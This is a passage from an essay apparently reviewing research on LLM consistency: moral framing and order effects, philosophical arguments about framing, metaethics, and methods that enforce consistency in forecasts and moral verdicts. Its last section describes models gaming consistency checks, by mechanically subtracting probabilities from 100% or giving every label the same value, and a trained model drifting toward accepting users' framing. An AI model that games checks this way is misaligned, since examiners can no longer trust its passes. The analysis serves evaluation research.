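Credibility alone doesn't explain the effect of third-person retellings very well. If models had been discounting what narrators said in their own favor, switching to the third person should have led them to blame the other party more. Instead, they more often blamed everyone or nobody. But their explanations also became more confident, as one would expect if they took the third-person story as fact. Examiners could test this by stating in both versions that the account is accurate and complete. If the verdicts still changed, doubts about the narrator couldn't be the reason.

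Some changes of wording add nothing that could plausibly matter to a moral verdict. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) describes a test of 550 sentences about fairness, each in 26 versions that differed only in pronouns and markers of gender or number. It reports widespread bias across six families of models. Changing "I" to "you" might affect how a claim sounds, but it is hard to see why changing "he" to "she" should make the same excuse more or less fair.

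### When neither option is better

Many dilemmas are hard because neither option is clearly better, and a small push can then change the answer. Huang models the effect with a formula:

chance of supporting the action = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's own rating of the action from −1 to 1, m is how far the wording pushes the answer, and s is how gradually the answer follows the rating. Suppose m and s are both 0.3. If the action is rated 0, two opposite wordings give 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. If it is rated 0.9, they give 98% and 88%, a gap of 10 points. A test made up of easy cases could therefore miss a strong bias. But being close to a tie doesn't necessarily make a model sensitive to wording. GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning turned off, was close to a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas, and the wording hardly changed its answers.

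Switching between two equally good options isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who takes one route home on Monday and an equally quick one on Tuesday has done nothing wrong. The same may be true of options that are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Suppose you can't decide between a career in law and one in music, and then the law firm offers another $1,000 a year. If the careers had been equal, law would now be better. Many people would still be undecided, which suggests that the careers weren't equal to begin with.

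This defense works better for choices than for verdicts. If staying on a phone call and leaving it to help a roommate are both permissible, a model that tells one user she must leave and another that she must stay is wrong both times. The minimum error rate therefore still applies to models that present their verdicts as requirements.

A series of permissible choices can also end badly. Someone might trade the law job with the extra $1,000 for music, then trade music for the law job without the $1,000. Each trade looks acceptable if the careers are incomparable, but together they leave the person $1,000 a year worse off.

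*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tests changes that may matter morally. It uses 302 dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. One variation spells out benefits of breaking the rule, for instance that killing the leader could prevent further crimes. Another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your family. Each model answered every version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options, which should average out much of the format bias. Most of the shifts among the 22 models were toward breaking the rule, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

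None of these shifts is clearly a mistake. Preventing further crimes is an additional reason to act. Most people think they have special duties to their families, but a strict utilitarian would give every hostage equal weight, so a changed verdict could be right on one theory and wrong on another. The shift caused by mentioning the screams is closest to an ordinary framing effect, because kidnapped people are presumably terrified whether or not the story mentions it.

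Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person one version of each. Making the victim someone close raised the share who would break the rule by 12.2 points, emotional detail raised it by 10.5, and explicit benefits by 8.3. Most of the models responded most to the explicit benefits. The survey can't show which pattern is right, and its participants were mostly young Europeans. Many of the dilemmas also divided people. On 60% of them, between 30% and 70% chose to break the rule in the plain version. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive to context a model should be.

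Their data do help separate near-ties from real changes of view. A model that moves from 48% to 53% has reversed its verdict but barely changed its view. Models with more dilemmas near 50% generally reversed more verdicts. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were exceptions, with few near-ties but frequent reversals. Most of those reversals can't be excused as near-ties, so whether they were mistakes depends on whether the added context was a good enough reason to reverse.

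Oh and Demberg's results also partly fit the near-tie explanation. The models were highly accurate across formats when the choice was between killing pedestrians and swerving without harming anyone. Llama 3.1 70B was most stable when it could save more lives or save people instead of pets. But Llama 3 8B changed its answer about 45% of the time when the options differed only in how many would die, which few people would regard as a tie.

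### The older argument about people

Philosophers were debating what framing effects prove long before anyone tested language models for them. In 1996, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill reported that people's views on sacrificing one person to save five depended on whether the description was worded in terms of saving or killing. Both descriptions made clear that five people would live and one would die.

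In *Framing Moral Intuitions*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) used such findings to argue against the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. He argues, roughly, that wording and order don't affect what is right, so an intuition that depends on them is unreliable. Since framing effects are common enough that we ought to know about this unreliability, he concludes that we shouldn't rely on intuitions of a kind subject to these effects until something else confirms them.

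Joanna Demaree-Cotton replies that reliability is a matter of degree. A statistically significant difference between two groups shows that framing influenced some answers, but not that it determined most of them. She re-examined the experiments and estimated that roughly 80% of the judgments would have been the same under either description. Judgments that vary this little may be reliable enough to trust at first.

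Judgments that stay the same may still be wrong, but Demaree-Cotton doesn't need to show they are correct, because she is answering only the charge that framing effects make intuitions unreliable.

The philosopher Joshua May has defended moral beliefs in a similar way. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, criticize his estimates of how common framing effects are, and argue that the effects would be a problem even if his estimates were right. In the same way, if one in five thermometers in a box were faulty, anyone who took one out would want to compare it with another before relying on it, even though most of them work.

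The most comprehensive estimate comes from a meta-analysis led by McDonald (2021), which pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. It covers valence framing, in which a description emphasizes either good outcomes, such as lives saved, or bad ones, such as lives lost. The average difference between groups was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. If people are evenly divided overall, a difference of 0.50 means that about 60% choose an option under one description and 40% under the other. A difference of 0.22 means about 54% and 46%. The corrected figure favors Demaree-Cotton's view.

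But these differences are net effects. If 25% of people would switch in one direction and 17% in the other, the groups would differ by only 8 percentage points, even though 42% of people would change their answer. Researchers can see both changes only by asking the same people both questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. This design may still miss some framing effects, because people can try to make their second answer match their first.

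Professional philosophers, despite their training, showed order effects about as large as other people's in a 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman. The study compared 324 philosophers with 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 non-academics. Participants judged moral scenarios in different orders, including pairs in which someone saves five people by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley or by diverting the trolley onto a track where it kills one person.

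The order of the scenarios also changed whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. This is a serious problem for correcting unstable verdicts by appealing to principles. In a 2015 follow-up study, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on these issues, or after a delay in which participants were encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case.

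An order effect may come from an effort to be consistent. People who first condemn pushing someone in front of the trolley may then condemn diverting it so that their answers match, while people who begin with the diversion may approve of it and then face a harder choice about the push. An examiner who saw only the first group's answers would find them coherent, but reversing the order would show that this coherence depended partly on which case came first.

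### If there are no moral facts

The model in the earlier example advises one user to stay on her call and another to leave. Moral realists believe that there are facts about what each user should do, so if the two situations are the same in every relevant way, they would conclude that at least one piece of advice was false. A realist can add that some moral questions have no definite answer, but then the model shouldn't have answered so firmly.

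Anti-realists have to describe the fault differently. Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie think that no objective moral facts exist, so claims about what people are morally required to do are false. If they are right, both users received false advice, and making the advice consistent would not have made it true.

Expressivists think that moral judgments express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts. Allan Gibbard treats a conflict between moral judgments as something like a conflict between plans. Nobody can both stay on a call and leave it, so someone who adopted both plans for the same situation would have no usable guidance. The model's advice has this defect even if neither piece is false in the way a forecast can be.

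Relativists can defend the model further, because they hold that a moral verdict is true or false relative to a set of standards. If one wording leads the model to apply a standard of loyalty and another a standard of keeping commitments, both verdicts may be true by their own standards. This is still a problem for users, who don't know that the wording of their questions determined which standard the model applied.

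Consistency matters most on views that define a correct verdict by how well it would survive reflection. John Rawls described a process of adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they fit together, which he called reflective equilibrium. Some constructivists think that support from such reflection is what makes a verdict correct, though Rawls didn't claim that the process creates moral truth. For these constructivists, a failed check shows that the model hasn't finished the process. A model could also pass without having finished, because its judgments might still conflict with principles that nobody had tested. Two people, or two models, might also reach different equilibria.

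Many anti-realists can therefore still count a changed verdict as a fault, but they can't always use the f/2 bound to say how much of the advice was false, because that calculation assumes that each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer.

### If no rule fixes which cases are alike

Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy challenge the equivalence premise more directly. They hold that a feature can count in favor of an action in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. Fun is normally a reason to go on an outing, but a bully's enjoyment is no reason to let the bullying continue. Particularists therefore distrust any rule under which a certain kind of detail never matters. In their study of Reddit quarrels, van Nuenen and Sachdeva treated the weather as trivial, which it usually is, but it could decide who was at fault in a quarrel about a dog left in a parked car.

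Particularism allows some checks. Its defenders can accept that two cases identical in all other respects must also be morally identical. The order in which "yes" and "no" appear is part of the question, not the case, so they can still accept Huang's checks. Retellings need more care because someone has to read each pair and judge whether the changes matter in that particular story, which is much slower than having a model generate thousands of variants.

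That person is using moral judgment to decide whether the cases are alike. If such decisions were as sensitive to wording as verdicts are, examiners would be testing one unstable judgment against another. However, Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* describes an earlier experiment in which framing didn't affect people's intuitions about which features of a case are morally relevant. Those intuitions could still be wrong, but they may be a firmer basis for a check than the verdicts are.

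Some disagreements about which cases are alike are old and stable. The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out that a person's intuitions can be stable and still contradict each other, and gives the problem of moral luck as an example. Suppose two drivers look at their phones for the same few seconds, and one hits a child who runs into the road. Many people think that this driver is more to blame, that only luck separates the two, and that luck can't make anyone more to blame. These beliefs can't all be true. A model that blamed the drivers differently would fail a check that treated them as alike, but philosophers still disagree about which of the three beliefs to give up, so the check may be wrong.

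## What happens when models are made more consistent

Developers can try to remove a model's contradictions by changing its instructions, its training or the way it computes an answer. If consistency improves accuracy, the model's answers should also become more accurate. Testing this can show more than the correlation between consistency and accuracy among forecasters, because general ability might explain that correlation.

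### Forecasts that add up

Negation is the easiest rule to enforce. A developer could ask a model for the probability of an event and subtract that number from 100% whenever anyone asked about the opposite event. This forecaster would never fail a negation check, but it would have no new information about either event.

Fluri and colleagues tried a less mechanical method. They told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to first write down the opposite of the question, then answer both questions together. The model then reasons about the same pair whichever question it is asked, so its answers should be consistent more often. Separately, they told the models to rewrite each question in a standard form and answer that instead. The table shows the share of strong violations.

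| Model and instruction | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, answer the opposite too | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, use a standard form | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, answer the opposite too | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, use a standard form | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

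Answering the opposite question made both models more consistent on negation but less consistent on paraphrases. Putting questions into a standard form didn't help even with paraphrases, partly because the models didn't always turn paraphrases of the same question into the same form. GPT-4 was inconsistent on only five more sets of paraphrases out of 104, which could be chance, and Fluri and colleagues call it a small bit of evidence. The questions were about events after 2024, so nobody could yet tell whether the forecasts had become more accurate.

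Paleka and colleagues could measure accuracy, because their questions already had answers. They built a system called ArbitrageForecaster on top of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It answers a question in four steps:

1. It writes one or more related questions, such as the negation.
2. It asks the underlying model each question separately.
3. It finds the consistent probabilities at which a trader betting against the model would make the largest guaranteed profit.
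4. It returns the probability for the original question.

For a paraphrase, the third step averages the two forecasts in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

One round doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system answers the first with about 55% and the second with about 65%, because it compares each with a different rewording. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times. They enforced only three of their ten rules, partly because four rounds with every rule would have cost about $2,500 per question.

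The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Rule enforced | Failures of that rule | Average violation of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

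Enforcing negation made the forecasts less accurate and damaged their consistency elsewhere. Failures of the conjunction rule, for instance, rose from 20% to 65%.

The loss of accuracy does not contradict the theorem that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every outcome, because the theorem is about the total penalty for the set, which can fall while the penalty on one question rises. Suppose a model gives 80% to an event and 60% to its negation, and the procedure changes these to 62% and 38%. If the event happens, the total squared penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.29, but the penalty on the original question rises from 0.04 to 0.14. If GPT-4o mini was worse at negated questions than at the originals, combining the two answers would have made the better one less accurate.

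Enforcing the expected-evidence rule worked much better. The system queries the model about a second event and about how the first depends on it, so the model uses more information. Accuracy improved and the average violation fell for all ten rules, although the share of failed negation checks rose from 43% to 53%.

This is the best result for the view that consistency improves forecasts, but averaging may explain much of it. Enforcing the paraphrase rule improved the Brier score almost as much, even though it added no new information, perhaps because an average of several noisy estimates tends to be more accurate than a single estimate. Comparing these systems with a plain average of repeated answers would help separate the two explanations, but nobody has done so. Paleka and colleagues conclude that enforcing a rule didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules.

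### A tournament of moral arguments

Moral verdicts can't be graded with a Brier score, so an experiment on them needs some other sign of improvement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, to argue better about moral dilemmas, hoping it would also judge them better.

The three Google DeepMind researchers took the dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. A larger model extracted 185 candidates and wrote each as a conflict between two duties. A logic program then confirmed that in 156 of them a person could fulfil either duty but not both. The small model wrote arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics.

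For each dilemma and theory, the model wrote eight arguments and then judged them in a tournament, comparing all 28 pairs in both orders for a total of 56 judgments. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made arguments like the winners more likely, with a penalty for length.

The model also reasoned privately before writing each argument. Because rewarding the final argument can distort this reasoning too, the researchers masked it so that the reward adjusted only how the model wrote the visible text.

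They then tested the model on other benchmarks, including ELEPHANT, the collection of requests for personal advice.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

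The model's verdicts depended less than half as much on the order of the options, but none of the other measures improved much and two got worse. The model also used "must" and "should" more often and words such as "because" and "though" less often, and the share of indirect replies to requests for advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts reaches them in the easiest way, by starting from whatever premise the user supplied.

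The gain in consistency didn't extend to the model's own judging. When it compared pairs of arguments written by people, its preference depended on the order of the arguments in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards.

Much simpler methods also reduced sensitivity to order. Putting four chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt cut the rate of changed verdicts to 2.1% and the rate of siding with both narrators to 26.8%. But the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases and declared 32 of 587 easy dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from five. Four arbitrary examples cut the rate of changed verdicts to 4.3%, though the model still sided with both narrators 48.8% of the time. Since even arbitrary examples had this effect, a model evidently doesn't need better moral judgment to become less sensitive to the order of the options.

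The study's title is stronger than its evidence about validity. Siding with both narrators is a failure of the swapped-parties check, so measuring how often the model does it is a test of consistency, and a soft one. Accepting the user's framing may be a fault, but the trained model scored its own replies on this measure. A larger Gemma model's scores also showed that acceptance had risen, although the two models often disagreed about individual replies. The fables have an answer key, but finding the moral of a fable is arguably more a test of reading than of moral judgment. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that one kind of consistency can improve without another, but only indirect evidence that the model's moral verdicts got no better.

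The researchers also rewarded good arguments rather than consistency itself, so training directly for consistency might work differently. They ran each version of the training only once, on a single small model. They tried two variations, one without masking and one with invented dilemmas instead of literary ones. Both produced about the same gain in consistency when options were reordered, but they left the model more inclined to side with the narrator than the main version did.

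### Reducing the effect of framing

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed the framing of moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations by emphasizing a particular value, stressing the short or long term, or making an option more vivid. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then chose between two options.

Their method, VALIGN, tries to hold a model to its own stated values. It first tells the model to step back from the presentation of the case and rely on its core values. It also changes the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes while reading:

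- The researchers ask the model which values it bases its decisions on, record its internal state and turn this into a direction. They add this direction to the internal state whenever the model reads a case.
- They measure how the state shifts when a case becomes more vivid or its time frame changes, and remove the four directions that account for most of these shifts.

The average flip rate fell from 28.6% to 13.2% for Meta's Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% for Alibaba's Qwen, and from 21.9% to 18.2% for a model from the French company Mistral.

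The effect on accuracy was mixed. For medical emergencies, all three models agreed with the answer key more often, by 0.2 to 8.2 percentage points, but they were still right only 46% to 54% of the time, about what guessing between two patients would achieve. On conflicts between obligations, the change ranged from a loss of 18.8 points to a gain of 16.5. Llama, whose flip rate fell most, lost accuracy under all three kinds of framing, while Qwen gained under all three. Holding a model to its own values can make its decisions steadier, but if the values are poor, the decisions will be too. Hwang and colleagues explain the losses in a similar way.

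Some of the flips that VALIGN removed may also have been reasonable. In one example, the researchers treat "a post unsafe for people" and "a contested idea raising an open debate" as descriptions of the same facts. A moderator could sensibly delete the first and keep the second.

Consistency and fairness improved together in a study of social stereotypes. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) used a benchmark of stories that mention two people from different groups, followed by questions such as which of them has some good or bad quality. The story doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say it is unknown. In the DeFrame method, the model answers, rewrites the question with the opposite slant, writes itself guidelines for a fair reply and then revises its answer. Across eight models, this reduced bias by 93% on average and the difference in bias between the two slants by 92%.

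The two improvements didn't have a single cause, though. For gender stereotypes in one Llama model, just asking the model to revise its answer cut the bias score from 4.8 to 0.3, but the gap between the two slants grew from 3.9 to 5.1. The full method narrowed the gap to 2.5 and left the bias at about 0.3. So most of the gain in fairness came from a step that made the model less consistent. The benchmark also makes it unusually easy to improve both bias and consistency at once, since a model that always replied "unknown" would score perfectly on both.

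### Using coherence to find answers

Other researchers have used coherence to extract knowledge from a model without telling it any correct answers. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search. It presents each statement twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the model's internal state each time. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns an internal state into a number between 0 and 1. If p₊ is the probe's number for "yes" and p₋ its number for "no", training minimises:

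(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term enforces the negation rule, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that a probe that met both conditions would distinguish true statements from false ones, and theirs did moderately better than asking the models directly.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that every yes-or-no feature of a question meets these conditions, not just truth. Suppose half of a set of film reviews end with the word "banana" and the other half with "shed". A probe could give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" for every banana review, and the reverse for every shed review. The two numbers always add up to 1 and show no uncertainty, so the probe gets a perfect score without tracking anything about the films. When Farquhar and colleagues added such words to reviews, the method often detected which word was present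 instead of whether the review was favorable. If the text stated a character's opinion of the film, the method could detect that opinion instead.

The formula also gives truth and its exact opposite the same score, because swapping the two numbers doesn't change the result. Researchers therefore usually report whichever of the two readings is more accurate, but they need an answer key to identify it.

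Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement and got much better results. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels, such as "true" or "false" for each of 2,560 claims, with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. For each claim, the method shows the model all the other claims with their labels and measures the probability the model assigns to that claim's label. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The weight α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same sum, both labelled correct.

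Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It labels a few examples at random, usually eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label the model finds most probable, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and chooses the one with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely the larger the fall and the longer the search has run.

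The search can return to examples it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels and compared them with models trained on correct or human labels.

| Task | Trained on correct or human labels | Trained on labels from the search | Contrast-consistent search |
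|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

Wen and colleagues found that a model that had never seen a correct answer did almost as well as one trained on thousands of them. They thought the results were too good to be true, so they deleted the labels from the file and repeated the experiment.

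They also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. When another Anthropic model scored its replies, the assistant did as well on average as one trained with the company's human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code.

These results are good evidence that a search for coherence can lead to correct answers. But the kind of consistency that examiners check contributed less than mutual predictability did. Removing the penalty for contradictions made the results only moderately worse on questions about common misconceptions. The penalty was essential in the task of choosing the better reply, because without it the search nearly always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributed most to the results and that the logical rules mainly prevented this failure.

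Mutual predictability depends on concepts the model already has. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, since the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality. This result fits C. I. Lewis's view of witnesses well, because coherence amplified only knowledge that the model already had.

On moral questions, the search could find the concept of what most people approve of instead of what is right. A model that has read a large part of the internet probably has a clear concept of what most people approve of, and labels based on it would predict each other very well. If most people are wrong about something, the search could therefore return labels that are highly coherent but wrong. The benchmarks can't rule this out. In the test of helpful and harmless replies, for example, the "correct" answer was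 the majority opinion of four people.

The blog task also shows that consistent judgments can often be wrong. Five human annotators never contradicted themselves by choosing post A over post B and also B over A, yet they were right only 60% of the time.

### Training on a check and testing with it

Training a model to pass a consistency check can make passing weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions, and its right answers pass the check 95% of the time and its wrong answers 60% of the time. An answer that passes is then right about 79% of the time. If training makes every answer pass but leaves accuracy at 70%, an answer that passes is right only 70% of the time, because the check no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. If training also raised accuracy to 90%, the model would be more trustworthy, but the check still wouldn't help find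 the remaining errors.

A failed consistency check means the same thing however developers trained the model. Training can make a pass less informative, and how much less depends mostly on whether the model has an easier way to pass than getting better at the task. For example, it could subtract its first probability from 100% to get the second, or give every example the same label. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to satisfy the measure without becoming more accurate, as some of their own adjusted forecasters did. To cover many rules without applying all of them to every question, they suggest training on a random selection for each question.

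Examiners can also keep some checks out of training. Someone who tested the negation-enforced forecaster only on negation would have seen failures fall from 43% to 9% and might have called it an improvement. Testing the conjunction rule, which the system hadn't enforced, revealed the damage. The held-out checks have to be of a different kind from those used in training, because a forecaster that subtracts from 100% will also pass negation checks about events it has never seen. Developers also have to avoid choosing whichever version of a model does best on the held-out checks, because doing so repeatedly is in effect training on them.

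Paleka and colleagues also propose having a second AI system write checks that the first is likely to fail. This should make shortcuts harder to rely on, because the checks change as the first system does. The genetic algorithm that searched for Leela's worst contradictions was a simple version of this idea.

An adversary rewarded for making a model fail can earn that reward by writing faulty checks. It could present two cases as equivalent when they differ in a small but relevant way, and the model would then fail for answering correctly. Someone therefore has to verify the checks, which is easier when they test rules of probability than when they retell a quarrel. Even sound new checks only restore an examiner's ability to notice unstable answers, and a model that is consistently wrong will still pass them.
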